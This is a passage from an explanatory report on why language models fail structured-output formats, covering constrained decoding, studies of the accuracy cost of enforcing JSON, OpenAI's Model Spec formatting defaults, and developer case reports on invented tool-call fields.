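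Removing the fence also repairs fewer replies than the maths results suggest. In *Why Does Structured Output Fail?*, only 48% of the 681 fenced replies matched the schema after the fence was removed. The share was 90% for Sonnet 5 but 45% for Haiku 4.5, whose replies often broke a length limit as well. A fair test would therefore parse each reply twice, once as sent and once without the fence. The difference between the two pass rates is the share of replies that one line of code can fix.

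This works well for JSON but less well when the requested file itself contains fences. Lee and Kang tested three kinds of extractor on Markdown documents. The extractors failed on 1% to 2% of plain documents, but on nearly all documents whose outer fence was shorter than, or the same length as, a fence inside it. Such documents are uncommon in ordinary use. When they gave 16 models 248 real requests for Markdown files, about 2% of the replies had faulty boundaries.

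One of those requests was for a four-slide presentation about computer bit masks. Claude Opus 4.5 put the whole file in a code fence and used fences of the same length for the code examples inside it. The extractor stopped at the first closing fence, so the user got only the first slide and part of the second, with no error message.

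## Experiments on enforcing a format and what it costs

A developer can strip a code fence from a finished reply, or use constrained decoding to stop the model from writing one. Constrained decoding makes almost every reply parse, but researchers have argued since 2024 about whether it also makes the answers worse. Most recent experiments suggest that blocking tokens does limited harm by itself. Models lose more accuracy when they have to solve a problem and format the solution at the same time.

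### Blocking tokens one at a time

At each step, a language model gives every token in its vocabulary a probability, and the software running the model picks one. Constrained decoding adds a filter, called a mask, before the pick. A program follows the grammar and works out which tokens could legally come next. It sets the probability of every other token to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to one. Nguyen, Silva and colleagues (2026), in *Constrained Decoding*, give a formula for this, which in simpler notation is:

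    new probability of t  =  p(t) · allowed(t) / Z

Here p(t) is the model's own probability for token t, allowed(t) is 1 if t is legal and 0 otherwise, and Z is the sum of p(t) over the legal tokens.

Suppose a program needs a JSON object and the model has only three likely ways to begin:

| First token | Model's probability | Legal start of a JSON object? | Probability after masking |
|---|---|---|---|
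| "Sure" | 0.6 | no | 0 |
| A code fence | 0.3 | no | 0 |
| An opening brace | 0.1 | yes | 1 |

Z is 0.1, so the brace's probability becomes 0.1/0.1, or 1. The mask also prevents closing remarks, because it allows only whitespace and the token that ends the reply after the final brace.

Masking doesn't change the model, which would still open with "Sure" 60% of the time without the mask. Constrained decoding therefore works no matter how strong a formatting habit is or which stage of training it came from, as long as the developer keeps the mask on.

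### What the guarantee covers

A JSON grammar guarantees valid syntax, and a grammar built from a schema also guarantees the field names and types. Neither can check whether a value is true, which is how Ray's 30-minute meeting became a valid calendar entry of 180 minutes. OpenAI's guide to its schema-enforcing feature, Structured Outputs, warns that the model may invent values when the input has nothing to do with the schema. Developers can reduce this risk by allowing null values and telling the model when to use them.

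The guarantee also doesn't cover incomplete replies. If the model reaches its token limit, the object ends partway through. A refusal doesn't have to follow the schema either, so OpenAI returns it in a separate field.

JSON Schema is a large language, and constrained decoding tools don't support all of it. *Good-Enough Structured Generation* found that some popular tools covered as few as 50% of 9,558 real schemas. Letting the model write freely and sending it any validation errors covered 95%, and usually added one to three seconds per schema.

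The benefit of enforcing a grammar depends on how well the model already follows the format. *Efficient Grammar-Constrained Decoding via Parser Stack Classification* (2026) tested models on 100 requests for JSON. Every model scored higher with a general JSON grammar than without one, and higher still with a grammar built from the schema. *STAGE* (2026) tested Qwen3-4B, a small model whose replies already parsed almost every time. With the grammar, the share of replies that fit the schema rose by three percentage points, but the share that exactly matched the reference fell by four.

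After the same model had further training on the task, adding the grammar lowered its schema validity by four points. A grammar that matched the schema exactly couldn't make a finished reply invalid, so the grammar may have differed from the schema, or some replies may have been cut off.

### The settings on offer

Companies sell several kinds of enforcement under similar names. OpenAI's reference documentation and its guide describe these:

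| Setting | What the service enforces | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| JSON mode | Valid JSON | Missing or renamed fields, wrong types, wrong order |
| Structured Outputs | JSON that matches the developer's schema | Wrong values |
| Strict tool call | Values that match the function's schema | Wrong function or wrong values |
| Custom grammar | Text that follows the developer's own grammar | Anything the grammar doesn't cover |
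| Python format | Valid Python | A program that doesn't work |

OpenAI calls JSON mode an older method and recommends using a schema instead where the model supports one. JSON mode also needs a prompt that asks for JSON. Without that instruction, the model can produce spaces until it reaches the token limit, because whitespace is legal in JSON. The service therefore returns an error if the word "JSON" appears nowhere in the conversation.

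Structured Outputs supports only part of JSON Schema. The developer must make every field required and forbid extra ones, and can nest objects up to ten levels deep. JSON mode is always on for tool calls, but the service enforces the function's schema only if the developer sets "strict" to true. Doing so fixed one of the faults in the case reports below.

Structured Outputs also produces the fields in the order given in the schema, while JSON mode lets the model determine the order. This small difference explains part of the dispute over the drawbacks of enforcing a format.

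### The dispute over "Let Me Speak Freely?"

Tam, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Let Me Speak Freely?*, tested whether requiring a format makes a model reason worse. Using models that are now obsolete, they compared free text with JSON requested in the prompt and with JSON mode. GPT-3.5 Turbo's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school-level maths problems, fell from 76.6% in free text to 49.3% with a JSON prompt and 29.9% in JSON mode. On Last Letter, where the model joins the last letters of four names, its accuracy was 56.7%, 25.2% and 1.8% in the same order.

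Tam and colleagues traced the worst of these results to the order of the fields. In JSON mode, all of GPT-3.5 Turbo's replies to the puzzle put the "answer" field before the "reason" field, so the model had to answer before writing out any working.

Parsing failures caused some of the other losses. Claude 3 Haiku's score on GSM8K fell from 86.5% in free text to 23.4% with a JSON prompt, but 60% of its JSON replies failed to parse. Tam and colleagues point out that parsing failures can't be the main explanation overall, because GPT-3.5 Turbo had almost none and still lost accuracy.

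JSON mode often helped when the task was to choose from a fixed list. Gemini 1.5 Flash's accuracy at choosing among 49 diseases rose from 41.6% in free text to 84.9% in JSON mode. Tam and colleagues suggest that limiting the possible answers prevented mistakes.

Their own test of full schema enforcement on GPT-4o mini showed much smaller effects than JSON mode had on GPT-3.5 Turbo. Accuracy was 2.9 points lower than with free text on GSM8K, 1.1 points lower on a puzzle about tracking shuffled objects, and 3.0 points higher on Last Letter.

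In *Say What You Mean*, Kurt replied on behalf of .txt, which makes the constrained-decoding library Outlines. Kurt's main objection was that the free-text and JSON conditions used different prompts. One of the JSON-mode prompts included the instruction to "use the tool" but didn't name a tool, mention JSON or list the fields.

Kurt reran the three reasoning tasks on Llama 3 8B with better prompts. Enforcing the format raised accuracy from 77% to 78% on GSM8K, from 73% to 77% on Last Letter, and from 41% to 44% on shuffled objects. The company has an obvious interest in this result, and the gains are small. The Last Letter improvement amounts to six of 150 puzzles. The schema for that task also required the answer to be four capital letters, so it enforced part of the content as well as the format. The rerun is good evidence that poor prompts caused the large losses, but it only weakly supports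 the claim that enforcing a format improves reasoning.

Castillo (2024), in *Structured outputs can hurt the performance of LLMs*, independently repeated Kurt's experiment and got similar results for Llama 3 8B. GPT-4o mini also did about equally well with and without a schema on GSM8K and Last Letter. On shuffled objects, however, its accuracy fell from 95.1% in free text to 89.8% with schema enforcement, and from 92.7% to 65.9% when the prompt included three worked examples. Better prompts therefore removed most, but not all, of the accuracy loss that Tam and colleagues had reported.

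### The request and the mask

Most of these comparisons changed two things at once, because one model received both an instruction to write JSON and a mask, while the free-text model received neither. *The Format Tax* (Lee, D'Antoni and Berg-Kirkpatrick, 2026) separated the two by testing each prompt with and without a mask. It defines the format tax as accuracy in free text minus accuracy in the required format. Right answers counted even if the format was wrong, so the scores measure task accuracy, not whether the output was usable.

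There was good reason to suspect the mask, because it checks only the next token, which can distort the choice between legal replies. Suppose two legal opening tokens are equally likely, and the model would finish a valid reply 90% of the time after the first but only 10% of the time after the second. If developers generated many replies without the mask and kept the valid ones, 90% would start with the first token. The mask leaves the split at 50–50, so half the replies start with the second token and are then forced into continuations the model would rarely have chosen. Researchers had developed several methods to correct this distortion.

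Lee and colleagues tested six open models on competition maths, graduate-level science and logic puzzles, in JSON, XML, Markdown and LaTeX. Of the 72 combinations of model, task and format, 39 showed a statistically significant effect. In 36 of these, the effect appeared when the prompt merely asked for the format. In the other three, a loss appeared only with the mask.

| Condition, averaged over the open models | Accuracy | Replies in a valid format |
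|---|---|---|
| Free text | 61.5% | not applicable |
| Format requested | 57.3% | 55.7% |
| Format requested and enforced | 55.7% | 92.2% |

The mask had a small average effect across all tasks and formats, but it looks more harmful for JSON in mathematics. The request alone lowered the six models' scores there by an average of 6.6 points, and the request with a mask lowered them by 11.0, so about two-fifths of the loss came with the mask.

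The mask was still probably worth using for software that needs a particular format. Lee and colleagues don't report how many replies were both valid and correct, but their figures allow a rough estimate. If each model's format errors and wrong answers were unrelated, the mask raised that share from about a third of replies to about half. Even with the mask, 8% of replies weren't valid, perhaps because some reached the token limit.

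Asking for a format may lower accuracy because the model then writes out less of its working. In about 110,000 pairs of formatted and free-text replies, the formatted reply was shorter 71% of the time. Right answers turned into wrong ones most often where the length changed most, in either direction. This is only a correlation, but it fits Ray's argument that a small model needs to write out partial results and that Ray's rigid schemas make it do this through field names, quotation marks and brackets.

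By contrast, the newer closed models Claude Haiku 4.5, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano lost almost nothing on average when asked for a format, and often did better. The older GPT-5 nano lost 5.2 points. This suggests that training can remove the format tax, though Lee and colleagues couldn't tell whether the companies had trained for it deliberately. They compared finished models, so the results also don't show whether preference training created the tax.

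GPT-5.4 nano did well with an enforced JSON schema, but with an enforced XML grammar its maths score fell from 88.9% to 29.5%. The XML was valid, but the replies were shorter and sometimes contained a placeholder, such as "Proceed to solve by algebraic constraints.", instead of an answer. GPT-5 nano scored 86.7% with the same prompt and grammar, so the task wasn't unreasonable. Lee and colleagues think the newer model's training had focused on JSON and didn't carry over to other grammars.

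### Can a mask make a right answer less likely?

Nguyen and colleagues argue that under fair conditions it can't. They hold the prompt and the model's reasoning fixed and look only at the final answer. At each token of the right answer, masking divides its probability by a Z of at most 1:

    P(right answer, masked)  =  P(right answer, unmasked) / (Z₁ · Z₂ · … · Zₙ)

The result can't be smaller than the original probability, as long as the grammar permits the right answer. In the proof, an answer is right only if it is also in the required format. The proof therefore shows that masking the answer can't lower the usable-output rate, but task accuracy can still fall.

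In the three-token example, suppose the model solves 90% of problems when it opens with "Sure" or a fence, because it then explains its working, but only 50% when it opens with a brace. Without a mask, its task accuracy is 86%, but only 5% of its replies are both correct and acceptable to the parser. With the mask, both rates are 50%. A researcher who reads the answers would report a loss of 36 points, but a developer with a strict parser would get ten times as many usable replies.

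The proof doesn't apply to this example as a whole, because the mask also changes the reasoning steps. Nguyen and colleagues treat constraints on reasoning separately and conclude that they can help or hurt.

In their experiments on eleven open models, masking generally helped when the prompts matched. In one experiment, the models first solved Last Letter puzzles in free text, and a second model then extracted the answer as JSON. Masking during the second step raised the score for Qwen3.5-9B's answers from 89.6% to 91.6%. Much of the benefit came from constraints on the content, such as requiring exactly four letters. Constraints that only enforced the format helped less consistently, since the models often followed the format anyway.

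A mismatched prompt probably also explains Galeone and colleagues' poor results with enforcement. Lee and colleagues left masking without format instructions out of their tests because it produced incoherent text.

Verma (2026) draws the opposite conclusion in a chapter of *Inference for Reasoning Models* called "The Format Tax Is the Decoder, Not the Request". Test conditions may explain some of the disagreement. In one of Verma's other tests, Qwen3-8B scored 51.6% on GSM8K with a limit of 256 tokens per reply and 93.2% with a limit of 1,024. In another, identical replies scored between 54.6% and 90.4% depending only on the rule for extracting the answer.

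*Repair, Not Improvement* (2026) describes a related problem with comparing a free reply to one that the mask limits to a single token. The masked model also has less room to work out its answer, so researchers would attribute the harm from stopping early to the mask.

### Model, schema and token limit

Fan (2026), in *Capacity, Not Format*, argues that how much a required format hurts performance depends on how much spare capacity a model has for the task. Fan tested four closed models on 100 of the hardest problems from the MATH benchmark, using three prompts. The first required only step-by-step reasoning. The second required a long JSON schema with fields for understanding the problem, known values, approach, checked steps and final answer. The third required the same content in ordinary prose, to separate the effect of JSON from that of longer instructions.

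| Model | Free text | Detailed prose | Long JSON schema |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 89.3% | 89.0% | 88.7% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 88.7% | 80.7% | 52.5% |
| GPT-4o | 56.2% | not reported | 44.0% |
| GPT-4o mini | 62.3% | 53.7% | 34.3% |

JSON changed no model's score by more than four points on the easier GSM8K problems, but it lowered the scores of three of the four models by at least 12 points on the hard problems.

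Haiku lost 36 points mostly because it ran out of tokens. Fan limited replies to 2,048 tokens, and Haiku reached the limit in 49% of its JSON replies. With a limit of 8,192 tokens, its JSON score rose to 84.0%, less than five points below its free-text score. GPT-4o mini never reached the limit, and raising it barely improved the model's score, so the limit doesn't explain that model's loss.

The length of the schema greatly affected scores. With only a reasoning field and an answer field, none of the four models lost more than one point. With only an answer field, GPT-4o scored 17.0%, compared with 56.3% in free text, because it had nowhere to write its reasoning.

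Fan points to efficiency as the reason for this pattern, a more precise explanation than "capacity." Sonnet and Haiku solved almost the same share of the problems in free text, so free-text accuracy can't predict which of them will struggle with JSON. But on problems that both models solved, Sonnet typically needed 94 tokens and Haiku 665, which left Haiku much less room for the schema.

Sonnet seems unaffected by format requirements, but the evidence for this is also uncertain. In a separate set of runs, it scored 93% with the long schema, but two later repeats gave 60% and 63%, while its scores in the other conditions stayed the same. Fan attributes the drop to a change in how Anthropic served the model and keeps the original figure. If Fan is right, a developer using the same prompt and model name would have seen scores suddenly fall by about 30 points, but another possibility is that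 the long schema itself greatly lowers Sonnet's score.

Fan also compared ways of getting structured output from GPT-4o mini on the same problems:

| Method | Accuracy | Tokens per reply |
|---|---|---|
| Free text | 60% | 752 |
| JSON mode | 51% | 436 |
| Long JSON schema in the prompt | 34% | 852 |
| Forced function call | 10% | 328 |

With only 100 problems, the gap between free text and JSON mode could be chance, but the drop with a forced function call is too large to be. The model had to fill in the function's values without writing any text first. When Fan made the call optional, GPT-4o mini used the function in only eight of 100 replies and scored 57%. GPT-4o often wrote its working before calling the function, and scored about the same as in free text.

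None of these settings used a strict schema decoder, so Fan's results provide little evidence about how a mask affects accuracy. They show that an interface can lower accuracy by leaving the model no room to reason, whether or not a mask blocks individual tokens.

### Where the two 2026 papers agree and differ

Lee and colleagues found that some models reason less well when they have to answer in a set format, and that letting them reason first recovers much of the loss. Fan found the same, but they disagree about which models are affected. Lee and colleagues see the main divide as between open models and recent closed ones, while Fan expects any model to lose accuracy once the task is hard enough.

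Claude Haiku 4.5 showed no loss in Lee and colleagues' paper but lost 36 points in Fan's. The settings explain most of the difference. Lee and colleagues allowed 8,192 tokens and used a maths schema with only two fields. When Fan raised the token limit or shortened the schema, Haiku's loss nearly or entirely disappeared.

Fan's evidence that the strongest models also lose accuracy when they must answer in JSON is weak. Claude Opus 4.7 solved 96.2% of 133 competition problems in free text and 91.0% in JSON. The difference is seven problems, which could be due to chance. Combining this test with one on graduate-level science gives a statistically significant result, but Fan chose to combine them after seeing the data.

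This difference matters little to developers in practice. Both papers imply that developers have to measure how much enforcing a format hurts performance on their own model, schema and task, because a result for one combination may not hold for another.

### Solving first and formatting afterwards

In 2024, Tam and colleagues tried to enforce a format without lowering accuracy. They had the model answer in free text, then used a second call to convert the answer into the required format. For most models, accuracy was almost the same as with free text alone.

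Lee and colleagues tested both this method and hidden reasoning on their six open models. In hidden reasoning, the model works through the problem in a separate block before writing its reply. The table compares both methods with a single formatted reply.

| Method | Average change in accuracy | Significantly better | Significantly worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second call to format the answer | +6.8 points | 42 of 72 combinations | 2 of 72 |
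| Hidden reasoning | +9.2 points | 43 of 72 | 11 of 72 |

Hidden reasoning also improves accuracy in free text, so not all of its 9.2-point gain comes from reducing the format tax. An LLM judge rated the models' essays and other prose lower when the models were asked for LaTeX, even after the researchers removed the markup. A second call recovered some of the lost quality, but hidden reasoning did little to help and sometimes widened the gap.

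Fan used a single prompt that told the model to think first in plain text and then write the JSON:

| Model | Free text | JSON from the start | Reasoning, then JSON |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 89.0% | 54.3% | 82.0% |
| GPT-4o | 53.0% | 42.0% | 58.3% |
| GPT-4o mini | 59.6% | 37.4% | 56.7% |

Haiku recovered about 80% of its loss, and GPT-4o mini recovered about 87%. GPT-4o did better than it had in free text, perhaps because the longer prompt gave it a helpful plan.

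In this one-prompt version, the reasoning is extra text, so a strict parser would reject every reply unless the program first cut out the JSON. A second call avoids this, but it roughly doubles the number of tokens and can introduce new errors. When the second prompt gave Qwen3-8B a LaTeX grammar but no examples, its score on the logic puzzles was 36 points lower than with free text. When the prompt included examples, the score was slightly higher than with free text.

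Nguyen and colleagues tested a lower-overhead method that turns the mask on partway through a reply. The model reasons freely until it produces a chosen trigger token, and the mask then enforces JSON for the answer. This added fewer than 15 tokens, but the program still has to separate the JSON from the reasoning before it.

Hidden reasoning is the most convenient option where a model offers it, because the visible reply can be pure JSON. In Fan's small test of Opus 4.7 on competition maths, hidden reasoning raised the JSON score from 91.0% to 94.7%. Where a model doesn't offer it, a schema with a reasoning field before the answer field is a reasonable compromise, provided the service keeps the fields in order.

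### Code inside JSON

These results don't carry over directly to code. Lee and colleagues warn against applying theirs to code generation or function calling, where a grammar can rule out real errors as well as presentation mistakes. Requesting code inside a JSON string adds another problem, because JSON and the programming language both give the backslash a special meaning.

In Python, the search pattern `r"\bcat\b"` finds the whole word "cat". Inside a JSON string, each backslash must be doubled. If the model forgets to do this, the JSON is still valid, because `\b` is the JSON code for a backspace character. The parser accepts the reply and Python runs the program, but the search looks for backspaces and never finds the word. Schema enforcement can't prevent this, since both versions are legal strings.

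The mask can sometimes repair such an error. The pattern `\d`, which matches a digit, is illegal in JSON with only one backslash, so the mask blocks the "d". If the model then outputs a second backslash, the code is correct. If it outputs "n", which is also legal, the Python string contains a line break and causes a syntax error. If it outputs "b", the pattern becomes a backspace, and the program is wrong but raises no error.

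The opposite mistake, escaping a line break twice, also produces valid JSON, and it caused the near-zero pass rates mentioned earlier. A developer can avoid the problem by asking for code as plain text. OpenAI's custom tools accept plain text by default, so the code doesn't have to pass through a JSON string.

### Grammars for code

A programming language's grammar can be a weaker filter than a JSON grammar. In the three-token example, a Python grammar would block the fence but not "Sure", which is a legal variable name. It would allow "Sure, here is the" as a complete line, because Python can read it as a pair of expressions. The mask would not reject any of the greeting until the word "function". By then the earlier words would be part of the program, which would parse correctly but crash when run. A prompt that asks for code only, or a narrower grammar that requires the reply to start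 with `def is_leap(year):`, would prevent this.

Tests on SQL, the main language for querying databases, show the same gap between valid and working code. *Stay Within Your Bounds* (2026) tested three models using a method that guarantees correct syntax. Every version of the method produced only valid SQL, but the share of queries that returned the right result varied. That share rose substantially when the software kept several candidate queries open instead of committing to one token at a time.

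Grammars are more useful when the allowed options can be listed in advance. *Repair, Not Improvement* limited models to the tool names the developer had declared, which eliminated malformed tool calls and greatly improved accuracy for small models. Similarly, a grammar could have stopped the small code model described earlier from defining `Add` when the test called `add`. It could not have checked whether the function added the numbers correctly, because that requires running the code.

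## Case reports: what AI companies and developers have documented

AI companies have published some of the formatting habits they want in their models, and developers have described how those habits affected real software. These reports can show that a failure happened and sometimes suggest a cause, but not how common the failure is, because people seldom write about replies that parsed correctly.

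### A setting for who is reading

In May 2024, OpenAI published the first draft of its *Model Spec*, a public description of how its models should behave. The draft raises the same problem as the leap-year prompt. If somebody asks for code and gives no other context, should the model reply with a chatty explanation or "just a runnable piece of code"? OpenAI wrote that the best answer was hard to derive from a principle such as helpfulness, and that it was impractical for a model to do so during each request. It also thought that users benefit from a default that stays stable over time.

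The draft included a setting called "interactive", which the application would attach to a conversation:

| Value | Default style of reply |
|---|---|
| True (the default) | Markdown, a chatty tone and clarifying questions |
| False | Minimal formatting, no chat, and nothing except the requested content |

Further instructions in the request could override any of this. The application would choose the value, so the model wouldn't have to infer whether a student or a script had sent the prompt. OpenAI said it was still building the setting.

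OpenAI meant the draft to guide researchers and data labelers creating RLHF data. The company had not yet used the draft in that form, but it had based parts of it on its existing RLHF documentation. If those parts included the style defaults, raters who rewarded Markdown may have been following company policy as well as their own taste. That distinction matters because a company can change its policy much more easily than its raters' taste. But OpenAI didn't identify the parts, and the draft came out almost a year after GPT-4's June 2023 snapshot, so it is weak evidence about what caused that regression.

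Later versions of the Model Spec treated programmatic use differently. In its summary of the February 2025 version, OpenAI listed programmatic use among the basic standards for competent work, alongside factual accuracy and creativity, and put formatting under a separate heading. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, a commentary on that version, lists programmatic use as a guideline, which ranks below instructions from OpenAI, the developer and the user. A developer's instruction about format therefore takes precedence over the guideline.

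OpenAI revised its Model Spec again on October 29, 2026. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* argues that models need to understand people's intentions in situations that their instructions don't cover. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), the company retired most of its detailed style guidance, and the model's style should now adapt to what people prefer. This change did not necessarily affect the standard for programmatic use, which the 2025 version kept separate from style.

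Under a new subsection of OpenAI's rulebook, the model should use conversations, memories and other evidence to work out what somebody wants. That could help in a long chat, but a script that sends one short prompt supplies almost none of this evidence. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, summarizes the change as asking the model to grasp what people want instead of following instructions word for word. A developer who writes "JSON only" wants that instruction followed literally, so a model with good judgment should return only JSON. A model that misjudged the situation might add an explanation it expected the developer to like.

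All these versions are evidence only of how OpenAI wanted its models to behave. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the Spec as a target for training, and the company said in October that its models did not yet fully reflect the new version.

### When the default suits programs

Starting with the snapshot o1-2024-12-17, OpenAI's reasoning models, which work through a problem before they reply, avoided Markdown by default when developers used them through the programming interface. To get Markdown back, a developer had to put "Formatting re-enabled" on the first line of the developer message, which holds the model's standing instructions.

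In *OpenAI reasoning models*, software developer Willison quotes this rule from OpenAI's documentation and describes discovering it by accident. Willison had asked o3-mini to write a README, the introductory file of a software project. The model marked list items with typographic bullets (•) instead of the asterisks or hyphens that Markdown uses, which at first looked like a bug. When Willison added the phrase, the model returned proper Markdown.

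READMEs are usually Markdown files, so Markdown was part of the requested content. A rule that removes it from every reply fails here, just as a habit of adding it fails elsewhere, because neither depends on how the developer will use the text.

The default also caused display errors on a website that showed replies to people. In *O3-mini API*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, a developer describes a site that used ParsedownExtra, a program that turns Markdown into web pages. The site needed a code fence around any PHP code in a reply. GPT-4o and o1 included one, but o3-mini sometimes began directly with `<?php`, the tag that opens a PHP file, and the site then displayed the code incorrectly. A PHP interpreter could have run code that began this way, but a fence would have caused problems for it.

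One forum user suggested code that would add an opening fence whenever it was missing, the reverse of the extractors that remove fences. But if the closing fence were missing too, CommonMark would treat everything to the end of the document as code, including any explanation after the program. The developer solved the problem by putting "Formatting re-enabled" before each query, even though the documentation said to put it in the developer message.

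The fix didn't last for everyone. On the day OpenAI released o3 and o4-mini, another developer reported in *o3 / o4-mini Restore Markdown Formatting* that both models returned plain text even with the phrase. Nobody posted an official answer in the thread. One user recommended telling the model that the display required CommonMark, with code in labelled fences. A later visitor wrote that a fix had seemed to work for a while and then stopped. A developer whose display relied on the phrase would have seen this as a format regression, even though the model had become less inclined to use Markdown.

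Nikunj Handa of OpenAI told Willison that the company agreed the rule was weird. Handa called it a temporary measure that OpenAI "had to do" for its existing reasoning models, and said future releases would let developers ask for Markdown or plain text. Handa did not explain why the measure was necessary.

This episode is good evidence that a company can move a model's formatting far from the chat style, at least for one way of accessing the model. It doesn't show how OpenAI did this. The company could have trained the models to avoid Markdown unless a request contained the phrase, or added a hidden instruction to each request. Either way, as with the LangChain agent, which format was faulty depended on the program that received the reply.

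### Shortened code and typographic characters

The first Model Spec also covers incomplete code. OpenAI (2024) wanted the model to prefer output that people could use immediately, such as runnable code, over a partial version that needed more work. A function with "rest of the code unchanged" in the middle would not meet that standard.

Other guidance in the same section could lead to shorter code. OpenAI told the model not to write redundant text, which wastes users' time and developers' money, and not to repeat what it had already said in the conversation. Its example of the second point was about answering questions on code. This is sensible in a chat, because if a user asks for one change to a 300-line file, reprinting the whole file makes the change harder to find. But a program that overwrites the old file with the reply needs all 300 lines.

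A rater following both rules would have to decide whether the unchanged lines were part of a usable file or just repetition, which again depends on who receives the reply. Preference training could therefore reward placeholder comments, though this is an inference from OpenAI's wording, not a documented cause. The limit on reply length could also explain the placeholders, since OpenAI told the model to avoid answers that the limit would cut off. A model that learned to save tokens for this reason might shorten code even if every rater preferred the complete version.

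Typographic characters raise a similar problem. The README that o3-mini wrote for Willison contained a hyphen that prevents a line break in "High‑performance" and a dash instead of a hyphen in "2.0–style". These look fine on a page, but a program that searches the file for "High-performance" with an ordinary hyphen won't find the first phrase, and Python would stop with an error if either character replaced a minus sign in code.

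In Willison's sample, the characters appeared in prose, where they did little harm. A user in the thread about o3 and o4-mini complained more broadly that the model nearly watermarks its output with long dashes and other unusual characters. Neither report identifies a cause. The model could have learned the characters from professionally typeset text during pretraining, or raters could have liked their polished look. Either would produce the same output.

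Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, contains routines that repair Unicode characters in the model's tool calls, which is also an indirect sign that unsuitable characters reach code. The developer Armin Ronacher found these routines while investigating a different fault. His account of that fault is the most informative of the case reports.

### Correct edits with invented fields

Ronacher's case concerns a harness, the software around a model that passes it tools, reads its tool calls and returns the results. Ronacher (2026), in *Better Models*, describes a problem with the file-editing tool in a harness called Pi. To use the tool, the model supplies a file path and a list of edits, each with the exact text to replace and the new text. In the failing calls, the model added something else, as in this invented example:

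    {
      "path": "dates.py",
      "edits": [
        {
          "oldText": "year % 4 == 0",
          "newText": "year % 4 == 0 and (year % 100 != 0 or year % 400 == 0)",
          "requireUnique": true
        }
      ]
    }

Pi's schema has no field called `requireUnique`, so Pi rejected calls that included it and had the model retry, even though the edit itself was usually right. In the rejected calls that Ronacher inspected, the old and new text were correct to the last byte.

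Ronacher saw many other invented fields, including `matchCase`, `notes`, `cost` and `oldText2`. Claude Opus 4.8 and Claude Sonnet 5, two of Anthropic's newer models, produced them, but none of the older Claude models did. Ronacher left Claude Fable out of the test because Anthropic's classifiers might have silently passed the requests to Opus.

The fault was hard to reproduce. It never appeared when Ronacher simply asked a model to edit a file. It appeared in longer sessions, after the model had read files, diagnosed a problem and written an edit of several lines, and even then only in some of them. Ronacher could reproduce it only with session records from another user, Petr Baudis:

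| What Ronacher tried | Calls with invented fields |
|---|---|
| A fresh request to edit a file | none |
| Continuing Baudis's session with Opus 4.8 | about 20% |
| Continuing it without the model's earlier reasoning | about 10% |
| Turning on strict tool calling, which enforces the schema | none |

A 20% failure rate is a serious nuisance in this kind of work. An agent would get through ten edits without a rejection only about 11% of the time, assuming each call failed independently. Removing the earlier reasoning would raise that to 35%. Pi reported each error and let the model retry, so the failures mostly wasted time and tokens.

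Ronacher chose the session because it showed the problem, so the rate is a poor guide to how often Pi's users in general encounter it. The comparisons between the rows are more useful, and suggest that something in the session's history triggers the fault and that the earlier reasoning contributes to it. They also show that strict tool calling is an effective remedy, at least in Ronacher's runs.

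A general compliance test could easily have missed this problem. Opus 4.8 was among the best models in the August 2026 test described earlier, but that test used short question-answering tasks. Ronacher's short request also worked every time. A developer would have had to replay a long editing session to find the problem.

Some faults are rare. Pawar describes a model that, around the four-hundredth request, returned an invented date, eight items where the schema allowed five, or an object with a missing field. If a fault affects one request in 400, ten test cases have a 97.5% chance of missing it.

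### Did a forgiving harness teach the habit?

Ronacher's leading explanation is that the newer models learned the habit during reinforcement learning. Anthropic now has its own widely used harness, Claude Code, and Ronacher thinks the company probably trains its models in it or in something very similar. He examined the Claude Code client's compressed code and found that the client tolerates many mistakes. It accepts alternative names for fields, converts values of the wrong type, discards unknown fields and retries malformed calls, mostly without notifying the user.

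Suppose a model adds a `notes` field while training in such a harness. The harness drops the field, the edit succeeds, the tests pass and the model earns the full reward. An attempt without the field earns the same reward, so training does almost nothing to discourage adding it. Graders that extract the code before running it create the same problem with text around the program.

Ronacher's explanation differs from the one about pleasing readers. People who use a coding agent mostly look at the edited file or the finished program, so raters would have little reason to prefer a field called `cost` in the middle of a tool call. If Ronacher is right, training on checkable tasks alone can make output less usable.

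However, leniency doesn't explain why the fault appeared only in newer models. Equal rewards should leave an inherited habit unchanged, but the older Claude models didn't add these fields, so something must have made the newer ones start.

The second part of Ronacher's account might fill this gap. Claude Code's editing tool has a flatter structure than Pi's. It takes a path, the old text, the new text and an optional flag for replacing every match. Long training with this tool could strongly bias the model toward edits in that format, which then interferes with its use of tools that have a different structure. Fields such as `requireUnique` and `matchCase` resemble an optional flag at the end of an edit, so the model may have been adding a flag that Pi's tool doesn't have, though this doesn't explain `cost` or `notes`.

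Neither part explains why removing the earlier reasoning halved the failure rate. The reasoning may have made the session look more like those in training, or it may have contained details the model then tried to record as fields. Ronacher's results can't distinguish between these possibilities.

Ronacher also could not see how Anthropic trains its models. The Claude Code client's code is evidence that Anthropic's product accepts malformed calls, but the training environment could be stricter. An outsider could still test part of the idea by replaying Baudis's session with two versions of the editing tool, one nested like Pi's and one flat like Claude Code's. If the invented fields disappeared with the flat version, that would support the explanation based on the tool's shape. Testing the effect of leniency would require training two copies of one model, one in a harness that discards unknown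 fields and one in a harness that rejects calls containing them. Researchers could do this with an open model.

Ronacher considers the fault a change for the worse. Opus 4.5 adapted very well to other editing tools when it was released, and he had expected later models to work with any tool that came with good instructions. Developers of other harnesses now have a harder task because Anthropic doesn't document Claude Code's internal tools. It does document a text-editing tool, but Claude Code uses a different format.

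Discarding unknown fields, as Claude Code does, would be risky. Dropping a stray `requireUnique` field is harmless if the rest of the edit is right, but some of the invented fields were called `oldText2` and `newText2`. They were empty in Ronacher's example, but if a model put a second edit there, the harness would discard it and report success. Strict tool calling avoids this by preventing the model from writing the field.

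### Models that return no free text

Developers used to rely on the prompt to get output in the right format, but companies have gradually built format controls into the API. JSON mode came first, in 2023, and OpenAI's *Introducing Structured Outputs in the API* (2024) then announced schema enforcement.

In September 2026, a start-up called TypeSafe AI released Jev, a model that can't write free text. The developer gives it some information and a set of questions with fixed possible answers, and Jev returns a choice and a probability for each question. The company's founder, Diogo Almeida, worked at OpenAI on the methods that made language models good at following instructions and holding conversations, which led to ChatGPT.

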